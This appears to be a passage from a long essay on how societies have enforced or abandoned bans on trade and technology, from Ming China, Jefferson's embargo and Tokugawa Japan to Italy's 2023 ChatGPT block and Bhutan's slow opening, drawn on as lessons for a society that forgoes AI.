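Stephen Kotkin blames a loss of conviction among officials. In *Uncivil Society* (2009), written with Jan Gross, he argues that there was hardly any organised opposition outside Poland and that the communist establishment gave way. Stegmann's account of East Germany partly supports this, since people who had applied for exit visas led most of the first protests and organised opposition groups mattered little. Bleiker's *Nonviolent Struggle and the Revolution in East Germany* (1993) quotes a member of the Stasi, the secret police, who said that its officers had feared the people more than the people needed to fear them.

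Fear differs from disbelief, but either would make officials reluctant to fight. If Kotkin is right, governments may stay in place for years, and then a modest shock should bring them down quickly and with little violence. This fits 1989 well, except in Romania. However, historians infer much of the officials' disbelief from the fact that they gave up.

If nationalism drove the collapse, trouble should have followed national lines once people were free to organise. This fits the later part of the collapse best. The three communist federations, the Soviet Union, Yugoslavia and Czechoslovakia, all broke up, and in December 1991 more than 90 per cent of voters in Ukraine chose independence. Nationalism explains less about 1989, when communists lost power in Poland and Czechoslovakia before any Soviet republic had declared independence. But it helps explain why East Germany, unlike Hungary, did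 not survive as a country, since its people had no separate nation of their own.

Mikhail Gorbachev's refusal to use force explains the timing of the collapse most precisely. Soviet troops had crushed revolts or reforms in East Germany in 1953, Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968. In December 1988 Gorbachev told the United Nations that every nation must be free to choose its own system. If the bloc's rulers depended on Soviet tanks, one would expect them to fall soon after their people believed him, and nearly all at once. On 4 June 1989 Polish voters overwhelmingly rejected the communists in a partly free election, and Moscow did not intervene. By the end of the year communists had lost power, or were losing it, across the bloc.

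Chinese troops cleared Beijing of protesters on the day of the Polish election, killing hundreds at least, and the Chinese Communist Party still governs. Romania is also an awkward case, because it had had no Soviet garrison since 1958, and its ruler, Nicolae Ceaușescu, ordered his forces to shoot but fell when the army changed sides. Gorbachev's decision also cannot explain why so few people wanted to keep the old system once they could be rid of it.

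### Cultural pull and the end of compulsion

These explanations are compatible if Western prosperity determined what people would choose and force determined when they could choose it. In the secret survey of 1988–89, 64 per cent of the young respondents largely or fully agreed that they were convinced of the Marxist-Leninist view of the world, and 78 per cent that they felt closely attached to East Germany. In March 1990, 75 per cent of voters chose a party that supported unification. Some of the young had surely hidden their opinions, even though the survey was collected in a sealed urn. Others may have been attached to the only country they expected to live in, an attachment that mattered little once they could choose another. Western cultural attraction had not brought down the government in three decades, but it determined within months what would replace it.

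Envy of Western living standards may also have weakened the rulers' will to compel obedience. Gorbachev had toured western Europe as a rising official in the 1970s. Boris Yeltsin, later Russia's president, visited a supermarket near Houston in September 1989 and wrote that the full shelves made him despair for the Soviet people. If such comparisons persuaded enough officials that their system did not deserve defending with tanks, envy also helped to end compulsion, though more slowly. The television studies cannot test this because no one surveyed Politburo members.

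A free society that forgoes a technology would rely little on compulsion to maintain its rule against it. Cultural attraction would influence its elections from the start, so its government could see support for the rule falling in the polls and respond, perhaps by easing the rule where it hurts most. East Germany's leaders, by contrast, had no reliable way of knowing how many people would abandon them. A society that keeps its rule by consent therefore mainly risks gradual repeal, rather than the sudden collapse that mainly threatens societies relying on force.

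A government that never promised consumer plenty should be less vulnerable to comparison with richer neighbours, because it has not told its people to judge it by what those neighbours can buy. Suppose a country's income is 50 per head and grows at 2 per cent a year, while its neighbour's is 100 and grows at 5 per cent. A government that promised to match the neighbour is 50 short today and about 257 short after twenty-five years. A government that promised only a decent life for everyone, at a constant cost of 40 per head, is 10 ahead today and 42 ahead after twenty-five years.

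But people do not take their standards only from their government. East German television carried no advertising from 1975 and tended to show material ambition in a bad light, yet Western programmes still made some viewers want more. The increase was small, about 5 people in 100, and it need not have turned anyone against a government that had promised something else. Modest promises probably help only if people already value what the society offers instead. No government in the Soviet bloc ever tried to make such promises. Bhutan, whose kings ranked happiness above output and kept television out until 1999, comes closer.

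## Smuggling and the limits of trade bans

Western television left some East Germans wanting goods that their own shops did not sell. A society that forgoes a technology will also have members who want it, even if most people support the ban, and someone will offer to smuggle it in for a price. Smuggling needs only a willing minority, so it can begin long before there is any risk that voters will repeal the ban.

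### When smuggling pays

A ban makes a product scarce at home while it stays as cheap as ever abroad, and the gap between the two prices pays the smuggler. Suppose he buys a device abroad for *c* and sells it at home for *P*. Customs officers catch him with probability *q*, take the device and fine him *F*. On average he makes

(1 − *q*)*P* − *c* − *qF*,

so smuggling pays as long as *q* is below (*P* − *c*)/(*P* + *F*). If the device sells for $150 at home, the share that officers must catch to make smuggling unprofitable is:

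| Price abroad | With no fine | With a $200 fine |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 33% | 14% |
| $50 | 67% | 29% |
| $10 | 93% | 40% |

If AGI keeps making foreign goods cheaper, a restraining society will move down this table even if it changes nothing. Its officers would have to catch about three times as many devices to keep smuggling unprofitable.

Competition among smugglers lowers the home price until it just covers their costs and risks. If devices cost smugglers $10 each and officers seize two in five but impose no fine, the price settles near $17. The ban then works like a $7 tax that raises no revenue, and a local workshop that makes something similar for $150 loses its customers.

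Heavier fines help, but they also make bribery more tempting. A smuggler caught with a $150 device and facing a $200 fine would pay the officer up to $350 to let the device through. If officers usually settle for $20, the official penalty hardly matters, and the device reaches buyers for about $30. The government can hire more inspectors, pay them better and have others monitor them, but this costs more as the price gap widens. Otherwise the ban weakens, as officers seize enough to satisfy their superiors and let the rest through.

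### Ming China's sea ban

The Ming dynasty, which ruled China from 1368 to 1644, forbade private overseas trade from its early years, but for long periods officials did little to enforce the ban. The gap between Chinese and foreign prices grew after silver was discovered in Japan in the 1530s, because Japanese buyers would exchange it for Chinese silk. Merchants met on Shuangyu, an island near Ningbo, and wealthy coastal families joined the trade. Zhu Wan, the official who destroyed the Shuangyu base in 1548, lost his post after such families turned the court against him, and killed himself.

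The court nevertheless enforced the ban strictly from 1550 to 1567. In *Autarky and the Rise and Fall of Piracy in Ming China*, Kung and Ma (2014) compared coastal prefectures by their suitability for producing silk, an indicator of how much trade each stood to lose. Strict enforcement raised pirate attacks everywhere, but the rise was 1.3 times greater in the silk prefectures. A commentary on their study by the Independent Institute, an American free-market think tank, puts the total at about one attack a year before the crackdown and about thirty a year during it. Many of the pirates were former merchants, and most were Chinese, though contemporaries called them Japanese.

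European traders were arriving in the same decades, and their demand for silk would also have raised potential trade profits most in the silk prefectures. The comparison therefore cannot fully separate the ban's effect from that of the trade boom it blocked. But both widened the price gap and gave merchants more reason to arm themselves.

In 1567 a new emperor opened a port in Fujian to licensed private trade, though not with Japan, and piracy dwindled. Ming generals had already beaten the largest bands by then, so the opening explains only part of the decline. The Ming court could suppress smuggling, but only by fighting something close to a war along its own coast. A society that forgoes a technology and governs by consent would probably repeal its ban rather than fight like that to enforce it.

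### Jefferson's embargo

In December 1807 Congress forbade American ships to sail for foreign ports. President Thomas Jefferson hoped to protect them from the British and French navies, then at war with each other, and to hurt Britain enough to make it change its policy. The ban held well. According to *The Welfare Cost of Autarky* (Irwin, 2005), the tonnage of American ships entering British ports fell by 80 per cent in 1808, and historians think smuggling remained small until late that year.

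The embargo gave merchants a strong incentive to smuggle. Imported goods became about a third more expensive in American ports, while prices of cotton, flour, tobacco and rice, which Americans normally exported, fell by 27 per cent. Irwin compares the effect to a tariff of at least 60 per cent. With a 60 per cent mark-up and no fines, a smuggler could lose three cargoes in eight and still break even. As the year went on, merchants defied the embargo more often and export prices began to recover.

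Irwin estimated the embargo's cost as the extra money Americans would have needed to go on trading as before. At embargo prices, the imports of 1807 would have cost about $113 million, and the exports and shipping that paid for them would have earned about $66 million, a difference of $47 million. He then subtracted about $14 million, mostly for customs revenue on goods that still arrived and for people's ability to switch to other products. The remaining $33 million was about 5 per cent of national income, with a plausible range of 4.2 to 5.5 per cent. Irwin's 2001 draft had estimated the cost at 8 per cent.

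The embargo lasted fourteen months, and voters' anger did more to end it than smuggling did. The House of Representatives had passed it by 82 votes to 45, but in February 1809 it voted 82 to 33 against keeping it. New England members of Jefferson's own party went from 19 to 0 in favour to 13 to 1 against. The South, which grew most of the export crops, split evenly, and Irwin mentions deep hatred of Britain as one reason. Material loss therefore did not determine how members voted. The embargo also had a weakness that a technology ban need not share, because it was meant to change British policy and had visibly failed to do so.

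### Napoleon's Continental System

In 1806 Napoleon banned British goods from the lands he controlled. French cotton spinners were then producing yarn at twice the British price, according to *What the Napoleonic wars teach us about protectionism* (World Economic Forum, 2015), the economist Réka Juhász's summary of her own research. A smuggler could therefore have lost half his yarn and still broken even, leaving aside transport and bribes. Some of Napoleon's commanders profited too, including Marshal Masséna, who sold permits for illegal trade in Italy until Napoleon confiscated the proceeds. In 1810 Napoleon began selling licences himself and put heavy duties on colonial goods, which moved much of the smugglers' profit to his treasury.

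British goods still reached the continent during the blockade, but often by long detours through the Mediterranean. Northern France, which had been closest to British suppliers, therefore gained much more protection than the south. Juhász (2018), in *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption*, used such differences to compare French regions. The better-protected regions expanded mechanised cotton spinning more, and they still had more of it long after peace returned. They also had higher industrial output per head until the second half of the nineteenth century.

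Even a leaky ban therefore had large effects wherever it made smuggling more expensive, but it encouraged the new technology rather than restraining it. In 1789 Britain had about 18,000 spinning jennies, the early hand-powered spinning machines, and France had about 900. By keeping out British yarn, Napoleon gave French firms a reason to mechanise. A society that banned imports made with AI but let its own firms use AI would likewise be building an AI industry protected from foreign competition. In a 2017 interview with the American Economic Association, Juhász warned against copying the blockade today because multinational companies can now move technology and people much more easily. For the same reason, a forbidden technology would reach a restraining society sooner.

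### British artisans and machines

Britain had the opposite aim of keeping its technology from getting out. In 1719 Parliament forbade craftsmen to emigrate to rival countries and set penalties for anyone who enticed them. According to a book extract published by Grove Atlantic, there were few reliable textbooks, so the surest way to steal an innovation was to bribe a skilled workman to leave his employer. John Holker, an exile born near Manchester, spent decades recruiting English workmen for the French government. Parliament responded with a series of Acts, described in ERIH's *On Early Technology Transfer*, that banned the export of essential machines and restricted the travel of skilled workers. In 1789 Samuel Slater, a former apprentice in an English cotton mill, left for the United States and rebuilt the mill's machinery there largely from memory.

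In *Damming the Flood*, Jeremy (1977) studied the records from 1780 to 1843 of the Board of Trade, which coordinated the controls. He found that the policy grew more contradictory and harder to enforce, despite the officials' great ingenuity. According to a blogger's notes on his article, *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution*, smugglers loaded heavy machinery at major ports and could insure it. An insurer who charged 20 per cent of a cargo's value must have expected to lose fewer than one cargo in five, so any surviving premiums are a good estimate of *q*.

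Many British industrialists also opposed the ban because it shrank their market, as Grace's Guide's *Expatriate British Engineers in the Industrial Revolution* notes. Parliament let artisans leave freely from 1824, allowed some machinery to be exported under licence from 1825 and lifted the machinery ban in 1843. From 1825 to 1843, mechanics could freely emigrate with the knowledge to build machines that could not be exported without a licence.

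The laws may still have delayed the transfer of technology somewhat. Jeremy's *British Textile Technology Transmission to the United States*, a study of the Philadelphia region between 1770 and 1820, attributes the timing of the transfer to market forces, technical constraints, and efforts both to encourage and to discourage it. France's slow adoption of the jenny is weak evidence that the bans worked, because French wages were low and a labour-saving machine was worth less there.

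### Goods, knowledge and use

A ban on exporting knowledge is harder to enforce than a ban on importing goods, because knowledge has to get through only once. If 100 artisans try to leave and officers stop 95 per cent of attempts, there is less than a 1 per cent chance that none gets through, and one emigrant like Samuel Slater can train a whole industry. If officers seized 95 per cent of smuggled goods instead, smugglers would have to charge twenty times the foreign price for the rest to cover their losses, and few people could afford them.

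Leaked knowledge does little harm to a society that forgoes a technology, because the society only has to keep people from using the technology. Germany, for example, still knew how reactors work when it decided to close them. A government that wants a monopoly on a technology, by contrast, must keep the knowledge secret.

People get around a ban on using a technology faster when neighbours and inspectors cannot see them using it. A power station is impossible to hide, and a field of modified maize is fairly easy to test, but a hearing aid with a forbidden program looks like any other. Other goods fall somewhere between, and smugglers bring in small, valuable ones faster than bulky ones.

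Software combines all of these problems. A trained AI model is a file, and once it is on the public internet, copying it takes almost no effort, so it leaks the way knowledge does. Running it takes chips and electricity, which are goods, and a whole hospital service would need so much of both that inspectors could find it. The difficult cases are models small enough to run on computers that people already own for permitted purposes.

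### Italy's block of ChatGPT

In an early ban on an AI service, Italy's data protection authority ordered a block on ChatGPT on 31 March 2023, citing privacy concerns. The American company OpenAI had released the chatbot four months earlier. The Decoder's *ChatGPT reinstated in Italy but OpenAI still under review* (2023) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would defer to the government and stop offering the service in Italy. Because the supplier enforced the ban itself, Italy avoided the enforcement work at which the Board of Trade had failed.

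Italians quickly looked for ways round the block on ChatGPT. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, found that on the first working day, Google searches about virtual private networks (VPNs), which can hide a user's location, were 52 points higher on a 100-point scale than other countries' searches predicted. The increase faded over the next three days. Use of the less detectable part of Tor, a network that conceals where a user is, rose by about 9 per cent over the week. These figures don't measure how many people regained access to ChatGPT.

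The effect on work was smaller than it first seemed. That early version, which covered about 8,000 programmers in Italy, Austria and France, estimated that Italian programmers who belonged to organisations released new software half as often for two business days and then recovered. The revised study, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), covered more than 36,000 programmers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, and found no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of their output. Less experienced programmers were about 10 per cent more likely to produce something in the first two business days, perhaps because the chatbot had been distracting them or giving them faulty code. The one clear overall loss was that Italians closed reported bugs and tasks about a third less often.

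Both results come from a few days in 2023, when ChatGPT was new and programmers could still use GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant also built on OpenAI's technology. Losing a service that had run a country's tax offices for ten years would be far more disruptive. *Beyond Code* (2025), a later study of the same block, used only data from the block's first week, because people who got around it would make its effects look smaller than they were.

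The block ended after four weeks, on 28 April, when the authority let the service return after OpenAI gave users more information and easier ways to exercise their rights, ANSA (2023) reported. Italy had wanted changes to the product, so this was closer to a bargain than a defeat. The authority later fined OpenAI €15 million. In March 2026 a court in Rome annulled the fine because responsibility had passed to the Irish regulator once OpenAI had a recognised base in Ireland, according to Diritto.it's *OpenAI, annullata la sanzione del Garante privacy* (2026). The court did not rule on most of the privacy complaints. A single member of a bloc may therefore lack the legal power to keep up a restriction, even if its voters support it.

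Later evidence on national limits on AI services is thin, but it suggests that they hold best when the supplier applies them. The American order of June 2026 cut off everyone's access to Fable 5 within days, because the model ran on computers that Anthropic controlled. Nobody can similarly withdraw models that people have already downloaded. Limits also bind institutions more than individuals. Kreitmeir and Raschky point out that many companies prohibit VPNs on their own devices, so people in Italy probably got around the ban mostly at home.

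### Why some bans hold

A leaky ban can still keep a technology marginal. When the United States outlawed the making and sale of alcoholic drinks in 1920, smugglers and illegal distillers supplied them anyway. Estimates based on evidence such as deaths from liver disease suggest that drinking fell at first to about 30 per cent of its former level, then climbed back to 60 or 70 per cent. It was still about a third lower when the ban ended in 1933. A ban on AI that leaked as much could still leave a country with human doctors, teachers and judges, even if some people privately consulted a forbidden chatbot. Institutions are harder to supply illegally than individuals because they keep accounts, employ many possible informers and need a reliable service.

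The phase-out of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans, has held much better. Governments agreed in 1987 to limit them because they damage the ozone layer. In the 1990s smugglers brought thousands of tonnes into the United States, but the black market shrank as people replaced their old refrigerators and car air conditioners with models that used other gases. When emissions of one CFC rose again after 2012, scientists used air samples to trace much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down, and emissions fell.

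The smuggler's formula explains much of the difference. Substitutes lowered *P*, the price buyers would pay for the banned gas, and testing the air raised the chance of detection. Because nearly every government had joined, smugglers also had fewer places to buy, which raised *c*. An American drinker in 1925 had no substitute he liked as well, could drink unseen, and lived next to Canada, where sellers were willing to supply him. A society that forgoes a technology alone, beside neighbours who use it freely, will rarely be able to limit smugglers' supply in the same way. It may be able to negotiate a similar limit if foreign companies agree not to serve its territory, as OpenAI did in Italy.

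Public support matters in a way the formula leaves out. Where most people approve of a ban, they report offenders, and an officer who takes bribes risks being reported by his neighbours as well as caught by his superiors. If illegal use becomes common, users come to see the ban as a nuisance and can vote against it. Americans repealed Prohibition while it was still reducing drinking, partly because so many of them were breaking it and partly because the government wanted the tax on alcohol during the Depression.

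## Tokugawa Japan and Bhutan as states that managed their isolation

Ming China strictly enforced a trade ban for seventeen years, and Jefferson's America did so for fourteen months. The Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled Japan from 1603 to 1868, kept most foreigners from entering and all Japanese from leaving for more than two centuries. Bhutan, a Buddhist kingdom in the Himalayas, was less strict. From the 1970s it let in tourists, television and foreign money slowly and on its own terms, and its people were largely free to leave.

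### Japan's seclusion edicts

In the early 1600s Japanese merchants traded across South-East Asia, and in 1613 a ship built in Japan set out across the Pacific for Mexico. The shogun's government ended such voyages with a series of edicts between 1633 and 1639. The edict of 1635 made it punishable by death for Japanese people to go abroad, or to come home after settling overseas. In the same year the government limited the size of ships.

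The Tokugawa shoguns feared Christianity more than trade. Missionaries had converted perhaps 300,000 people, and the shoguns suspected that the converts would side with a foreign king. After a revolt of largely Christian peasants at Shimabara in 1637–38, the government shut out the Portuguese altogether. Portuguese Macau sent envoys in 1640 to ask to resume trade, and Japanese officials beheaded 61 of the party.

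Japan kept four channels open for trade. Dutch and Chinese ships came to Nagasaki, and three feudal lords handled trade with Korea, with the Ryukyu Islands (now Okinawa) and with the Ainu people of the north. Many historians therefore think the label "closed country" exaggerates Japan's isolation. But Bernhofen and Brown (2005) show in *An Empirical Assessment of the Comparative Advantage Gains from Trade* that the Nagasaki channel became narrow. Treaties limited the Dutch to one ship a year and kept them on Dejima, a tiny island in the harbour. They could sell only to agents of the shogun's treasury, which resold the goods for about twice what it had paid. By the mid-1840s Japan's recorded imports came to less than half a US cent per person a year.

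Large ships are the clearest case of restraint, because Japan had built them and then stopped. Steam engines are harder to classify. Japanese officials learned about many Western inventions from the Dutch, but hardly anyone applied them. Bernhofen and Brown cite research by Erich Pauer, who argues that Japanese craftsmen did not yet have the skills to absorb Western techniques. If he is right, Japan went without steam power more from lack of skill than by choice.

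### What still got in

The imports were mostly sugar, with some silk and woollen cloth and a few weapons. Knowledge probably mattered more. In 1720 the shogun Yoshimune eased the ban on Western learning for books that had nothing to do with Christianity. In 1774 a group of physicians published a translation of a Dutch anatomy textbook, after attending a dissection and finding the book's plates more accurate than those in their Chinese texts. Smallpox vaccine arrived through the Dutch in 1849. Leicht's penicillin example suggested that such a medicine might lead a society to abandon a restraint, but Japan imported the vaccine and kept its restrictions. The Dutch also had to give the government a yearly report on world events, so officials knew far more about the outside world than the public did.

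Smugglers brought in more, though nobody has a reliable total. When the government capped the Chinese trade in the 1680s, some junks began selling their cargoes offshore. The lord of Satsuma was allowed to sell a modest amount of Chinese goods from the Ryukyu Islands but sold a good deal more. In the 1830s the shogun's agents traced some of these goods to Niigata, hundreds of miles up the coast.

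Smuggling into Japan seems to have stayed small before the ports opened. Imports per person then grew about a hundredfold by the early 1870s, according to Bernhofen and Brown, which could hardly have happened if smugglers had already been meeting the demand. They add in a later summary that the prices of many imported goods fell by 30 to 75 per cent. Large-scale smuggling would already have lowered those prices. The death penalty for smuggling presumably deterred people whom a fine would not have, and the long sea crossing limited the number of sellers.

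### Whether Japan gave up the gun

Firearms are the most famous example of Japanese restraint, largely because of Noel Perrin, an American professor of English. His *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) describes how Portuguese travellers brought matchlock guns to Japan in 1543, and how Japanese smiths copied them so fast that by the end of the century Japan had more guns than any country in Europe. Its rulers then went back to the sword. From 1607 the government gathered the gunsmiths in one town, made them get permission for each order and approved fewer and fewer orders. Perrin thought that the samurai, the warrior class, disliked a weapon that let a peasant kill a swordsman, and that Japan could indulge them because it was an island country with few enemies. He was writing for readers worried about nuclear arms, and wanted to show that a people can give up a weapon they already have.

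Specialists have accepted much less of this. David Howell's 2009 article on the social life of firearms in Tokugawa Japan describes a countryside full of guns, which farmers used against boar and deer and officials treated as farm tools. Feudal lords still kept companies of musketeers. Both sides used guns heavily in the Shimabara Rebellion, a generation after the supposed renunciation.

Bernhofen and Brown note that Japan's weapons technology stagnated for two hundred years and that buyers prized the few Western weapons the Dutch brought. But a country at peace has little use for a better musket, so peace could explain most of the stagnation even if no samurai had disliked guns. The episode shows little more than that a government can hold a weapon at one level while nobody threatens it. When Western warships became a threat, the restraint ended within a few years. In 1850 the domain of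 Saga built a furnace from a Dutch manual to cast modern cannon, and the shogun's government set up its own armouries later in the decade.

### What seclusion cost

Bernhofen and Brown estimated how much richer Japan would have been in 1851–53 if it had been trading freely. They had good records of Japanese prices before the opening and of Japanese trade soon after it, so they valued the later trade at the earlier prices.

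Suppose a bale of silk cost 1 ryō (a gold coin) in closed Japan and a bolt of cloth cost 2. After the opening, Japan ships out 10 bales of silk and receives 8 bolts of cloth. At the old prices it has given up 10 ryō and gained 16, so it is better off by at most 6. The figure is a maximum because producing the extra silk draws workers and land away from other uses, and each further bale may cost more than 1 ryō. In general,

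gain ÷ national income ≤ *p* · *T* ÷ *Y*,

where *p* is the list of prices before the opening, *T* the list of net imports (with exports counted as negative) and *Y* national income. Multiplying each price by its quantity and adding up the results gives *p* · *T*.

For *T*, Bernhofen and Brown used the trade of 1868–75, before Western machinery began to arrive in quantity, and scaled it down for economic growth since the early 1850s. The gain came to about 0.22 ryō per person. Nobody measured Japan's national income at the time, but plausible estimates run from 2.4 to 4.1 ryō per person, which puts the gain between 5.4 and 9.1 per cent of income. They concluded that it was most likely no more than 8 or 9 per cent, and later summarised it as about 7. Bernhofen and Brown (2012) calculated from the labour and land embodied in the traded goods that suspending trade would have reduced the economy's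 productive capacity by 6.3 to 7.7 per cent.

About two-thirds of the measured gain came from woollen cloth and muskets, which Japan either did not make or made only in outdated forms. Without them the gain would have been only 2 or 3 per cent. Some of the demand for them was military, since Japan fought a civil war in 1868–69, and might have been lower in peacetime. The standard formula for gains from trade gives too low a figure because so much of the gain came from goods that were hard to replace. Japan's imports reached almost 4 per cent of national income by the mid-1870s, so with a trade elasticity of 5 the formula puts the gain at 0.8 per cent. Matching the measured gain of 7 per cent would require an elasticity of about 0.56.

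An older estimate, by Richard Huber in 1971, put Japan's gain from opening to trade at up to 65 per cent. Huber compared the 1840s with the late 1870s, by which time Japan was importing technology as well as goods, and he relied on urban wages. Later research found that real wages had risen little at best, and that those of urban day labourers may have halved. Some people clearly lost, as cheap foreign cotton forced as much as a fifth of the workforce out of textile work, while silk growers' prices doubled.

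The 7 per cent figure excludes anything Japan might have learned through trade. Bernhofen and Brown think that such longer-term effects were probably much larger, and Japan's later growth supports this view. In the 1850s Japanese spinners still worked by hand, while machines had cut the British price of cotton cloth and yarn by about three-quarters since the 1780s. Japan lost little for most of its seclusion, because the industrial revolution had not yet happened, but its losses grew in the last few decades.

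### Warships in Edo Bay

For sixty years Japan turned away foreigners seeking trade. It refused Russian envoys in 1792 and 1804. In 1837 shore batteries fired on the *Morrison*, an unarmed American merchant ship that was bringing home seven shipwrecked Japanese. An American commodore asked again in 1846 and left when officials refused.

Commodore Perry arrived in July 1853 with four warships and a letter from the American president, and promised to return for an answer. Within months the Japanese government lifted its ban on building large ships. He came back in February 1854 with a bigger squadron, and in March Japan agreed to let American ships take on supplies at two ports. Further treaties in 1858 opened the country to trade from July 1859 and capped its tariffs. Bernhofen and Brown describe the opening as involuntary and abrupt. Japan's rulers had seen Britain defeat China in the First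 Opium War and did not think they could resist.

Japan refused polite requests to end its seclusion for six decades, then gave in to armed ones within eight months. This counts against using Japan as evidence that peaceful pressure wears restraint down. Without the fleet, seclusion would certainly have lasted longer, though nobody can say by how much.

Seclusion met some domestic opposition. In 1839 the government arrested a group of scholars of Western learning, two of whom had criticised the firing on the *Morrison*. In 1854 a young samurai, Yoshida Shōin, rowed out to Perry's ship at night and begged to go to America, and the government jailed him. But nothing in Japan matched American voters' anger at Jefferson's embargo, although seclusion cost Japan a slightly larger share of national income than the embargo cost the United States. Unlike the Americans, most Japanese had no vote and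 had not lost an income they were used to, because they had never known foreign trade.

The Japanese government let people travel abroad from 1866, but Bernhofen and Brown report minimal net emigration in the first two decades of trade. They also say that most people's tastes hardly changed, although some residents began wearing bowler hats. The low emigration is surprising under the closure argument, which implies a rush to leave once travel was allowed. But a voyage to Europe or America cost far more than most Japanese could pay, so many who stayed may have had little choice.

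### Bhutan's slow opening

Bhutan had no motor road until the early 1960s and admitted its first paying tourists in 1974. Its fourth king, Jigme Singye Wangchuck, said in the 1970s that Gross National Happiness mattered more than gross national product, and the constitution of 2008 obliges the state to promote the conditions for it. Since 2010 a government-backed research centre has measured it through surveys covering nine areas of life, including health, schooling, culture and time use. People count as happy if they meet at least two-thirds of the weighted conditions. The index is an average in which each happy person counts as 1 and everyone else counts as the fraction of conditions they meet. In 2022, 48 per cent were happy and the rest met about 58 per cent of the conditions on average, so the index was 0.48 + 0.52 × 0.58, or about 0.78, up from 0.74 in 2010.

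Television was the technology Bhutan most clearly refused. In 1989 the government ordered people to take down the aerials and dishes that picked up foreign broadcasts, although families with video recorders could still watch tapes. The king lifted the ban in June 1999, during his silver jubilee celebrations, and allowed the internet that year. Cable companies soon offered dozens of foreign channels.

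Bhutan's tourism policy has lasted longer. Foreign visitors long had to buy a package with a minimum price, usually $200 or more a day. In 2022 the government replaced this with a flat fee of $200 a night, then halved the fee a year later when too few people came. Indians were exempt until 2020 and now pay roughly $15 a night. They made up most of the 316,000 visitors in 2019, so the charges limited contact with distant rich countries much more than with India.

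Bhutan's government also decided who belonged. In the late 1980s it imposed a single national language and dress code under the slogan "One Nation, One People". Bertelsmann Stiftung's *BTI 2026 Country Report Bhutan* (2026), a German foundation's assessment of the country's politics and economy, records the expulsion or flight of thousands of Nepali-speaking southerners, the Lhotshampa. Around 100,000 ended up in refugee camps in Nepal, and most later resettled in the United States. The bounded-community argument depends on control over membership, which a state can exercise by driving out people who want to stay.

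### Who leaves Bhutan

More than 66,000 Bhutanese now live or work abroad, nearly one citizen in ten, according to the National Statistics Bureau's *From Villages to Cities*. *Migration Dynamics in Bhutan*, a World Bank study (Alaref, Etang Ndip et al., 2025), attributes the recent surge mainly to migration to Australia, where the number of Bhutanese grew from 12,424 in 2020 to 25,363 in 2024. That average increase of about 3,200 people a year equals roughly a third of the births in Bhutan in 2024. Monthly departures through the country's main airport rose from under 500 before the pandemic to over 5,000 in early 2023, but that peak must have been brief or included many short trips, because the Australian total grew much more slowly.

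Bhutan is losing workers whom a small state struggles to replace. Alaref and colleagues surveyed 1,208 households by phone in 2024 and found that 53 per cent of recent emigrants had a university degree, against 7 per cent of working-age people. Nearly half had worked for the government, and a quarter in education. In 2024, 2,013 civil servants left their posts, 1,400 of them voluntarily, and more than half of all resignations were in health and education. About 16 per cent of nurses left in the latest count, so Bhutan needs one new nurse a year for every six it employs to keep the same number. A World Bank official called this "a classic case of brain drain" in the national broadcaster BBS's *Bhutan’s external migration surges twofold from 12,000 to 25,000 in 4 years* (2025).

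Pay explains much of the emigration. Most of the emigrants had earned less than 40,000 ngultrum (about $480) a month at home, while over 40 per cent of those working abroad earned more than 200,000. But the share working as professionals fell from 46 per cent in Bhutan to 3 per cent abroad, where six in ten worked in cleaning or care. Australia also lets the spouses of many foreign students work unlimited hours, so one student's visa could give a household a full-time income.

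Alaref and colleagues found that 55 per cent of emigrants' families received money from them, and that about 24,000 more people in Bhutan would be poor without remittances from all sources. Transfers from Australia were nearly $20 million in December 2023 and about $12 million in October 2024.

This outflow should not be blamed on Bhutan's restraint. Television had been legal for more than twenty years when the surge began. The economy grew by about 7 per cent a year from 2001 to 2019, mostly from selling hydropower. But hydropower employs few graduates, and by 2022 unemployment among the highly educated had reached 12 per cent. Bertelsmann Stiftung adds that the government drove out some senior officials when it introduced performance tests in 2022. Nepal, which has no comparable policy on happiness or television, counted about 2.2 million people abroad in its 2021 census, in a population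 of 29 million. That is nearly as large a share as Bhutan's, though many Nepalis work on short contracts and go home.

Bhutan's happiness index rose between 2015 and 2022, just before the country's largest wave of emigration, and its surveys have generally found educated people happier than farmers. People can report a good life at home and still leave for a much higher wage.

### What it would take to bring them back

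In the survey, people planning to emigrate said they would stay, on average, for about 70 per cent of what they expected to earn abroad, so they would accept a pay cut of roughly 30 per cent to live at home. The pay they would stay for was about three times what they currently earned, which implies that they expected to earn around four times as much abroad. Attachment this strong would keep people at home if foreign wages were up to about 1.4 times as high as domestic ones, but Bhutan faces a much larger gap.

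Nobody has published a good count of how many emigrants have returned. Alaref and colleagues had no access to border records, so they asked about intentions instead. Relatives said that 63.5 per cent of the emigrants meant to return. However, only 2 per cent would come back for the median wage of an educated worker in Bhutan, and one in five wanted a wage that only the top 1 per cent there earned. Unless wages at home rise a great deal, far fewer will probably return than intend to. The sample was small, and relatives were guessing for the emigrants. The survey also missed households in which everyone had left, and these may be the least likely to come back.

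Emigrants also lost some political influence. Bhutan stopped offering postal votes to citizens abroad in 2023, and turnout in the general election fell from 71 to 66 per cent. The government mainly wanted to save money, but those who left because they found life at home too limiting can no longer vote from abroad to change it.

### The Gelephu Mindfulness City

On National Day in December 2023, the present king, Jigme Khesar Namgyel Wangchuck, warned that Bhutan might end up with "more shops than customers, more restaurants than diners". ThePrint's *Bhutan’s population decline is an existential threat. Can GMC solve it?* (2026), an opinion piece by Rishi Gupta, quotes the speech and describes the remedy the king announced in it, the Gelephu Mindfulness City. The city is a special region on the Indian border with its own administration, under the formula "One Country, Two Systems". Its planners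 want an international airport, new monasteries, and businesses in finance, green technology and digital assets. They hope young Bhutanese will find work there instead of in Australia.

On 20 June 2026 the city's authority signed a letter of intent with SATO Technology Corps, a small Canadian company, for a hydropowered data centre to run AI. According to Bhutan News Network's *GMC collaborates with Canadian tech corp* (2026), the letter reserves 100 megawatts of power, beginning with a 5-megawatt phase, and the customers would be in India and the rest of South Asia. The two sides have a year to agree binding contracts. SATO may not be able to carry out the project, because it was losing money in early 2026 and its only existing site, a bitcoin mine in Québec that it is converting to AI, is 20 megawatts, a fifth of the planned size.

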